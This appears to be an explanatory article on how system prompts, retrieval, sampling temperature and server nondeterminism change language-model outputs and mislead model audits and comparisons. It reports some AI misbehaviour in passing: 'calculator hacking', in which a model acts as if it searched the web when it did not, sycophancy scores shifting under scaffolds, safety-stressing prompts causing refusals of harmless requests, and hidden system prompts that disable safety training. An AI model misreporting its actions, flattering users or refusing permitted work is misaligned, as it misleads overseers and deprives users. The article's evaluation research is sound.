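# How system prompts, retrieval and sampling temperature change language-model outputs and distort comparisons between models

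## What a deployment wrapper is and what evaluators compare

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Few people use one in that raw state. A company that builds a chatbot adds a *wrapper*, which consists of a system prompt (text placed before the user's message to set the task, style or rules), a chat template that formats the conversation, sampling settings that control how random the output is, and often documents that a search system has retrieved. Changing the wrapper can change the model's answers a great deal, even though its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

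That makes it harder to judge models by what they write. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights, so they compare samples of output. For example, a customer might check whether a reseller serves the model it advertises, or an auditor might repeat last year's bias test. Every such *behavioural comparison* uses text that a model produced in a wrapper, even if only the default one. The usual baseline is the *bare model*, which is the model queried with no system prompt, no retrieved documents and stated sampling settings. Even that baseline normally involves a template and a sampler.

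### How a language model produces text

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores, or *logits*, can take any value. As the paper on *EMTeC* (2024), a corpus of eye movements over machine-written text, explains, a function called softmax converts them into positive probabilities that sum to 1. It does so by exponentiating each score z and dividing by the total:

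P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns next-token probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A sampler draws one token from this distribution, say "all", and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

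The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives this product from the chain rule of probability. If "all" has probability 0.44 and the token after it has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.22. The probabilities of all the answers a wrapped model could give to a prompt make up its *output distribution*, and a single answer is one draw from it.

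Each generated token is added to the context, so a small change near the start can affect the tokens that follow. If an instruction makes "That depends" a more likely opening than "Yes", it also changes the context for every later token. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting in general leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the context and the activations, which are the network's intermediate values.

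### One message on its way through

The notation p(y | x; m, w) means the probability that model m in wrapper w gives answer y to user message x. For example, x could be "What is the capital of France?", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of user, assistant or system. Language models, whether or not they are trained for chat, continue a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's software guide *Chat templates* explains. A chat template therefore turns the list into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each message starts and stops. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints the code of one such template. Hugging Face warns that chat models perform drastically worse when these special tokens are wrong.

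The system prompt comes before the user's question. In the textbook example, it reads "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Answer concisely and correctly." With the user's six-word question, the model receives seventeen words plus the markers.

Sometimes a model's template adds a system prompt that the evaluator didn't choose. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the templates for two model families that it evaluates. The template for the Dream-7B models inserts "You are a helpful assistant" by default, while the one for the LLaDA-8B models inserts no system message. Both families generate text differently from the left-to-right loop described above, but their templates do the same job. An evaluator who sends the same message to both and keeps the defaults is comparing one model with a system prompt to one without.

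If the application uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system now finds documents related to the question and adds them to the input. For a question about the capital of France, it might find an encyclopaedia entry on Paris, or a page on Vichy, where the French government was based during the Second World War. The network processes either passage as more tokens in the same sequence.

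Then the model computes its scores and the sampler takes over. It divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, may discard the least likely tokens, and draws. If c stands for the full sequence that template, system prompt and retrieved passages have built around x, and q for the next-token probabilities after the sampler's adjustments, then

p(y | x; m, w) = Πₖ q(yₖ | c, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

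Template, system prompt and documents act through c. The sampling settings act on q directly.

Other papers group the parts of the wrapper differently. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) calls most of the wrapper a "prompting configuration". *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) writes a model as π(y | x; φ), where φ covers only the sampling settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes P(· | x, c) for an *endpoint*, one provider's service through which customers query a named model. Here c is the configuration that the customer requests, which may differ from what the provider runs. In p(y | x; m, w), w is whatever actually runs, known or not.

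### Four questions, and the wrapper's part in each

People compare outputs for at least four purposes, and whether the wrapper gets in the way depends on the purpose.

*Is this the claimed model?* Many customers reach models through resellers, or relays, which can save money by quietly serving a smaller model or a *quantized* copy, with weights stored at lower precision. An auditor compares the endpoint's answers with those of a *reference model*, a trusted copy of the model that the relay claims to serve. The aim is to detect different weights, but a very slight difference in the wrapper can mislead the test. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model on a Hugging Face service, a test that compares answers character by character flagged the endpoint in every trial because the service had dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to about 21%.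 Their own test flagged the endpoint in 19% of trials with or without the space.

Some wrappers are harmful, though. Zhu and colleagues also want their test to catch a hidden system prompt that disables a model's safety training, even when the weights are genuine. A customer would want to know about that. So only benign wrapper differences are a nuisance, and evaluators can't tell from text alone which differences are benign.

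*Has it changed over time?* In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, one model was still available under the same identifier. It continued to favour founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, where the provider changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings around an unchanged model, from *product drift*, where the provider replaces or removes the model. In the notation above, version drift changes w and product drift changes m. The identifier can stay the same in both cases.

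Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep the weights of these models, so a change in how the provider serves the model is at least a plausible explanation. Two of the providers the researchers contacted said they could not share details.

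The wrapper is a nuisance for a scientist who studies the effects of retraining. A regulator who relies on an old audit has a problem whether the model or the wrapper changed, because the audited numbers no longer describe the service. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that compliance documents may likewise refer to a model that customers no longer receive. Some disagreement between outputs is only sampling noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which repeated queries to the same version gave different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. It also cites a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour under one API name had reversed after two months. That change is far larger than a few per cent of noise, but the test does not show whether m or w had changed.

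To find out which of two models shows a behaviour more often, evaluators can put both in the same wrapper and count, provided the wrapper affects both alike. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that call a model repeatedly and combine the results (wrappers in a wide sense). Two scaffolds shifted the pooled safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among separate calls. On identical test items for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the gap between them moved by 35.6 points with no change to either model. Part of the reason may be that map-reduce stripped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the models were often answering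 a different kind of question.

In a *model–wrapper interaction*, the difference between two models depends on the wrapper. When the interaction is large, evaluators can't say which model is more sycophantic without specifying the wrapper. Using the same wrapper for both models makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for other wrappers.

When evaluators want to know whether a test result will hold in deployment, the wrapper is part of what they need to measure. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical services built on identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, which answers it as asked. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. Testing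 the model without a wrapper cannot reveal this difference.

Differences between the test environment and production caused large errors in OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations in the test environment and compared the result with production. The mismatch between environments, which includes tools and the sampling pipeline, accounted for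 most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

### Distance, false positives and power

Comparing output distributions takes a measure of how far apart they are. A standard one is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of answers. Suppose a question allows three answers, with these invented probabilities:

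| | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in wrapper 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model A in wrapper 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B in wrapper 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The differences between model A's two wrappers are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, so the distance is 0.20. The differences between models A and B in wrapper 1 are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so the distance is 0.10. In this example, changing the wrapper produces twice the distance that changing the model does.

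Evaluators have to estimate these probabilities from samples. They can't do this for free text without simplifying the answers, because almost every long answer is unique. Miao and colleagues ask endpoints to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They then sort each reply into a category, with one category for replies that break the format. This sorting can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one.

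The evaluator then uses a *two-sample test* to check whether two sets of samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The evaluator sets a significance level, often 5%, which is the maximum probability that the test rejects equality when the distributions are equal. The test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference, grows with the number of samples.

A *false positive*, in a comparison of models, is a finding that two models differ when their weights are the same. The 5% cap covers only false positives that occur when the wrappers also match. Miao and colleagues define the term this narrowly, counting a rejection as false only if the endpoint runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. Their definition excludes a rejection caused by a changed system prompt, though a customer who reads it as proof of a swapped model would still be wrong.

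### Two pairs, one difference

An evaluator never observes a model by itself. The samples come from p(· | x; m₁, w₁) and p(· | x; m₂, w₂), two pairs of model and wrapper, and the test concerns the equality of those two distributions. The evaluator usually wants to know whether m₁ and m₂ are the same. The distances obey an inequality that shows how the two come apart:

TV(m₁w₁, m₂w₂) ≤ TV(m₁w₁, m₁w₂) + TV(m₁w₂, m₂w₂)

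The left side is what the evaluator can estimate. On the right, the first term is the effect of the wrapper on one model, and the second is the difference between the models in a shared wrapper. If the models are identical, the second term is zero and any difference on the left comes from the wrapper. The wrapper effect can also hide a real difference between models. If model B's probabilities in wrapper 1 had been 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, an evaluator comparing it with model A in wrapper 2 would have found no difference.

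Collecting more data makes the false positives worse. Model A's outputs in its two wrappers are a distance of 0.20 apart. With 50 answers from each wrapper, an ordinary chi-squared test at the 5% level rejects equality about two times in three. With 200 from each, it nearly always does. The outputs do differ, but the weights are the same, so an evaluator who infers different weights from the test becomes more confident in a wrong conclusion as the sample grows.

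Miao and colleagues saw this with real endpoints. They applied up to 26 configuration changes to each of four models without changing the models themselves. Under the changes they class as large, such as a persona or a long neutral context, their test rejected GPT-6 Sol in every audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under the minor changes, so the size of the problem varies with both the model and the change. They acknowledge that when an auditor has only text, the test alone cannot determine whether a discrepancy comes from a substituted model, retrieval, tools or some other change in how the relay serves the model.

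## How sampling temperature changes a model's answers

Temperature is the easiest part of a wrapper to describe exactly, because it acts only on scores that the network has already computed. If token i has score zᵢ, a sampler at temperature T gives it the probability

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling divides each token's score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so T = 1 gives ordinary softmax. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores, and higher ones narrow them. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the top token has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. At T = 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the top token's probability rises to 0.87.

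| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities but not their order. The ratio is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the tokens' scores, so at a given temperature it depends only on the gap between the scores. If the top two scores are 1 apart, the top token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Temperature has little effect when the model is nearly certain. If two tokens have scores 5 apart and no others compete, the more likely one has probability 0.993 at T = 1 and above 0.9999 at T = 0.5.

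Small changes in each token's probability compound over an answer. If the candidate tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0 at every step, a 20-token answer made up entirely of top-scoring tokens would have a probability of about 0.03% at T = 1 and 5.7% at T = 0.5, about 200 times higher. At T = 2, it would be about one in 800,000. The total variation distance between T = 1 and T = 0.5 is 0.20 for a single token. For 20-token answers it is at least 0.73, because 88% of answers at T = 0.5 contain 16 or more top-scoring tokens, compared with 15% at T = 1. Real scores differ from step to step, so these figures only illustrate how fast the effect can grow.

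### Truncation and repetition penalties

Most samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the example at T = 1 loses its third token, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

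These settings interact with temperature. If the sampler applies temperature first, top-p at 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 1, because their combined probability is 0.91. At T = 2, their combined probability is only 0.81, so top-p also keeps the third token.

Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which temperature alone never does. If a rare behaviour always starts with a token that the sampler discards, an evaluator will never see that behaviour, however many samples they draw, even though the network gives the token some probability.

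A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty subtracts 1.5 from the top token's score in the example after its first use, the scores become 0.5, 1 and 0. At T = 1, that token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.31, and the second token becomes the most likely at 0.51. Unlike temperature and truncation, a penalty can change which token is most likely, so it can affect a model's output even at temperature zero. Some implementations also penalise tokens from the prompt, which makes words in the system prompt less likely to appear in the answer.

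Model developers recommend different sampling settings, so evaluators who follow their advice test models under different settings. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on rare facts that sources disagree about. They ran recent Qwen models at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, Gemma 4 models at the same temperature and top-p but with top-k 64, and OLMo models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. They ran the models they accessed through APIs at temperature 0.

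### What greedy decoding leaves out

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Software can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 it simply picks the highest-scoring token, a method called *greedy decoding*. Evaluators like it because one answer per question seems to be enough.

The price is that they see only which token came first, and learn nothing about its margin. Take three models that answer a question with one word:

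| | Yes | No | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Model C | 0.49 | 0.51 | No |

A and B are 0.48 apart and A and C are only 0.02 apart, but under greedy decoding A and B look identical and C looks like their opposite.

Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with "Well" with probability 0.6, and no continuation from there has a probability above 0.3. Any complete answer that starts with "Well" then has a probability of at most 0.18. Another answer starts with "Paris", which has probability 0.4, and continues with probability 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Greedy decoding never produces this answer because it picks "Well" as the first word.

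Temperature can also change scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that moving from T = 1 to T = 0 can raise the expected score on true/false questions from 2/3 to 3/4. Those figures fit a model whose chance of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. At T = 1, its expected score is its average chance of being right, 2/3. At T = 0, it is always right on questions where its chance is above 1/2, which are three quarters of the total.

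Miller also warns that greedy decoding can increase variance. If a model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 0 to 1, their variance across questions is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. At T = 1, an evaluator can get close to the lower figure by averaging many answers to each question. At T = 0, repeating a question adds almost nothing, so the evaluator needs more questions to get a more precise score.

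### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

On shared servers, the same prompt often produces different answers even with a greedy sampler, which makes no random choices. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. They also quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

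The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 makes 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds a great many numbers for each token, usually in 16-bit formats.

Rounding alone would give the same error every time if the order of addition stayed the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that results vary mainly because servers process customers' requests together in batches of varying size, and the software picks its order of addition according to that size. This differs from the common explanation that the parallel threads of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the argument,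 individual GPU programs can be fully deterministic for inputs of a fixed shape, but the shape changes. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that batch size varies with server load. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The most likely token usually leads by enough that such tiny errors make no difference. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, an error can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

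Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, over the same 32,640 token predictions, once with each sequence alone and once in batches of 32. When they ran the sequences alone a second time as a control, no predictions changed. In the 16-bit format fp16, batching changed the top token in 62 predictions, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all predictions.

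The number format matters a great deal. In a separate comparison, the same model had 45 changes in fp16, 320 in bf16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Both fp16 and bf16 have 16 bits, but bf16 uses fewer of them for precision, so its rounding steps are eight times as coarse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that the top token's probability was several times less stable in bf16 than in fp16 for four larger models.

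Even a rate of 1% or less per token can change many long answers. At 1%, an answer has an even chance of at least one change after about 70 tokens, if the changes are independent. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school maths problems in bf16, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Short answers vary much less. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two options and repeated each at least 30 times at temperature zero. The median model's answers agreed about 99.5% of the time and the least consistent model's 91.7%, while six models' answers never varied between repeats.

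A nondeterministic server can appear deterministic if it is tested at only one sequence length. In bf16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical differences with 512-token sequences at any batch size they tried. With 384-token sequences, they found none at a batch size of 32, but more than half of the steps showed a difference at a batch size of 8 or 16.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem either, because a seed makes the sampler's random draws repeatable but doesn't affect the order in which the server adds numbers. Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size removes this variation. With such software, all 1,000 completions in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. But it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking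 Machines Lab's version. Hosted APIs currently don't guarantee determinism, according to Didenko and colleagues. If an auditor gets two different greedy answers, they are therefore weak evidence of different weights unless the auditor knows how often the genuine model's own greedy answers differ on such a server.

The same errors affect sampling at higher temperatures, where they alter token probabilities instead of changing which token scores highest. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts through four models alongside randomly chosen other prompts and recorded how each token's probability varied. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Much of this follows from softmax, in which a small change δ in one token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.1 in the score moves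 the probability by about 0.025 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.99. These shifts are small compared with the 0.20 difference between T = 1 and T = 0.5 in the example above, but a test with enough samples could detect them.

### Two shapes of success curve

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects a model's chance of solving a given problem. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B on three benchmarks, which cover programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. For each model and question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. This is much more detailed than most benchmark reports, which give one average per model.

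For almost every question, the model's chance of answering correctly followed one of two curves as the temperature rose. In one, it started at 100% at temperature zero and fell steadily. In the other, it started at 0%, peaked at some positive temperature, and then fell.

The curve of success against temperature can take only two shapes if it has a single peak, as it did in nearly all the measurements. Without numerical noise, a model at temperature zero gives one fixed answer, so its chance of success there is either 1 or 0. At very high temperatures the text approaches random tokens, and the chance approaches zero. A curve that starts at 1 therefore falls, and one that starts at 0 rises to a peak and then falls. On a shared server the curve can start between 0 and 1, because near-ties between tokens may resolve differently from run to run.

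On some questions of the second kind, accuracy peaks at a temperature just above zero. Most are easy questions on which the greedy answer happens to be wrong, but a little randomness is enough to avoid it. A benchmark that uses greedy decoding would score the model zero on a question it usually gets right.

On harder questions, the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it solves a problem with probability P per attempt, K independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴷ. If P is 0 at temperature zero and 0.02 at temperature 1, greedy decoding never solves the problem, but 50 attempts at temperature 1 have a 64% chance of solving it at least once.

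The best temperature therefore depends on K, the number of attempts. According to Orly and colleagues' analysis, temperature matters with ten attempts mainly for questions that the model solves between about 2% and 27% of the time. The model will almost certainly solve easier questions within ten attempts at any sensible temperature, and it rarely solves harder ones at all. Spreading the attempts optimally over several temperatures gained about 10% over any fixed temperature for at least some values of K, but much less over a single temperature tuned to K. Comparing models at one fixed temperature may therefore favour whichever model that temperature suits at the chosen K.

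### Benchmarks that barely move, and one that does

Orly and colleagues found large changes on individual questions, but several studies from 2026 that varied the temperature found almost no effect on the overall result.

Pan and colleagues tested four models at temperatures 0 and 1 on all 1,094 of their questions, keeping everything else fixed. Their main score is the share of questions on which a model recalls every documented version of a disputed fact. Each model's score changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. The closest two models were at least 1.5 points apart at both temperatures, so changes this small could not have reordered them.

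Didenko and colleagues ran eleven models at temperature zero and again at the temperature each vendor recommends. None changed significantly on either of the two value scales. The rankings at the two settings had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. That is slightly less agreement than they got from repeated runs at one setting, so temperature had some effect on the order. A small effect is to be expected with two options and models that are almost always consistent, because a model picks the same option at any ordinary temperature if the two options' scores are far apart.

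Temperature doesn't necessarily matter more when answers are longer. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models look for flaws in engineering requirements and compared the results with experts' judgements. Error rates changed only modestly across five temperatures and didn't consistently rise or fall as temperature increased.

Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*. They tested six models at twelve sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, asking each to write programs that simulate mechanical systems. The success rate of ministral-3:14b fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, while two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. Raising the temperature therefore widened the gap between them and ministral-3 by about 12 points, which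 is an example of model–wrapper interaction. Most of the other models also did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning first. But gpt-oss:20b did better at higher temperatures when it was set to reason at medium effort, so even the direction of the effect can depend on another setting.

The kind of task probably explains part of the contrast. A program has to get every connection and parameter right, so one badly chosen token can ruin it. Gerstmayr and colleagues required the program's numerical output to match an expert's almost exactly, whereas Pan and colleagues asked for at most three sentences and accepted any wording. But the task can't explain all of it, because the Gemma models wrote the same programs and their performance stayed level as the temperature rose. Gerstmayr and colleagues suggest that developers designed these newer models for high temperatures.

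In their main ranking, the open-weight models ran at temperature zero, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 ran with their APIs' default settings. Small gaps between the open-weight and proprietary models are therefore hard to interpret, because the six models in the temperature test responded so differently to changes in temperature.

### How a stable average can hide changed answers

The two success curves show how an average can stay still while the answers underneath it change. Raising the temperature lowers the model's chance on questions that it solves greedily and, up to a point, raises it on the others. The two effects can cancel. Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions, half of each kind:

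| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each of the 50 questions solved greedily | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance on each of the other 50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected number solved in one attempt | 50 | 50 |
| Expected number solved within ten attempts | 50 | about 95 |

The ordinary score is 50% at both temperatures, even though the model's chance of answering correctly changes by 20 percentage points on every question. With ten attempts per question, the results at the two temperatures look like they came from very different models.

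Standard significance tests can miss this kind of change. Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If 100 questions had moved each way, the test would have shown no difference. Their other answer categories changed more than the main score, the share of fully complete answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced outright failures by 1.37 points and fully complete answers by 0.18, and raised partly complete answers by 1.55.

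Grading also hides changes because it treats many different texts as the same answer. A model that replies "Paris" at one temperature and "The capital is Paris" at another gets full marks both times. Someone measuring only accuracy can ignore the difference, but an auditor who compares the texts themselves will see two different output distributions reflected in the samples, even if every grade is identical. Matching the temperature would remove this difference, but some APIs no longer accept a temperature setting, in which case the auditor may have to estimate the temperature from the text.

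## How system prompts and role prompts change a model's answers

Unlike temperature, a system prompt can change which token has the highest score, because the network computes every score from the system prompt's tokens as well as the user's. In an invented example, a model can open its answer with "Yes", "Probably" or "No", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The operator adds "Avoid definite answers" to the system prompt, which changes the scores to 1, 2 and 0 and makes "Probably" the most likely opening, with a probability of 0.67. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.42, about twice the distance produced by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 with the original scores.

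### Why a prompt affects every word of the answer

A language model computes the next token's scores using *attention*, a mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens and weights some more than others. The system prompt stays in the context throughout, so an instruction to write formally can affect the fortieth word as directly as the first. The instruction also affects later words indirectly, through its effect on the words already generated.

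Training determines how much weight the model gives these tokens. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict ordinary text, where the opening often indicates what follows. A document that begins "I have practised tax law for thirty years" will probably go on to use legal terms. In *instruction tuning*, developers then train the model on example conversations and reward answers that follow instructions.

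Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that models learn to follow a *persona*, the character or expert described in a role prompt, during instruction tuning. They ordered models by how far developers had optimised them for system prompts, from Mistral, which has no default system prompt, to Llama. When given a persona, the more optimised models lost more accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and gained more on safety tests. The study covers only six models, which differ in many other ways, so tuning may not be the only cause. But the same system prompt affects some models more than others.

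Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as word counts and forbidden words. With 80 rules, no model ever followed all of them. This is partly because small failure rates compound. A model that follows each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 only about 9% of the time.

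Models also keep to their assigned roles less closely as a conversation goes on. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) had two small open-weight models hold 30-turn conversations in occupational roles. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role. Between the first five turns and the last five, the average score fell from 2.37 to 2.19 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.44 to 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. Evaluators who test only the first reply therefore miss this decline.

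### Format, tone, content and willingness to answer

Most of the text in commercial system prompts concerns how the product should operate. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), which covers 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, found far more operational text than language about values or refusals. Instructions about role or identity are also common, appearing in over 90% of the 1,309 system prompts in an analysis cited by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues.

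The most visible effect is often on format and length. Hu and colleagues asked a Qwen model to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote a short, plain request. With a writing-expert persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to consider. A judge model scored the first email 7 out of 10 and the second 9, although the request was essentially the same.

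Moving a detail from the user's message to the system prompt can change both the tone and the content of an answer. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rank four patients for an organ transplant. The model imitated African American dialect when the system prompt described the user as Black, but its tone was neutral when the user's message gave the same identity. The second and third patients also swapped places between the two rankings. Measuring only tone or only rankings would miss one of these changes.

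A system prompt can also change whether the model answers. Hu and colleagues' "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that models refused on one safety benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. However, *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts stressing safety made models refuse more harmless requests, though they never pushed refusals to 100%.

How much a system prompt changes refusal rates depends on the model and on the service around it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 protein-design requests under four framings: no system prompt, a description of the model as a senior researcher, a description of the user as a credentialed researcher, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, mainly because of the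 instruction to refuse. Most of the Claude refusals came back as blocked responses from Anthropic's API, and a filter of that kind would leave the system prompt little influence. The ranking of providers stayed the same under all four framings, but the gaps between them changed.

### What a role looks like inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a role in its activations, the intermediate values it computes. For each token, a layer's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a space with as many dimensions.

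*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps many roles in this space by averaging a model's activations while it plays each one, then finds the directions along which the roles differ most. On the main direction, the model's default assistant character lies only 3% of the range from one end. On the next nine directions, it lies between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. The main direction therefore seems to measure how much a role resembles the default assistant.

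This structure is similar across models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the positions of 275 roles along the main direction correlated above 0.92 between the three models studied. Pushing activations towards the assistant end also made *base models*, which have had no instruction tuning, produce more helpful and agreeable characters. Instruction tuning therefore probably builds on characters already learned from ordinary text, which qualifies Hu and colleagues' account.

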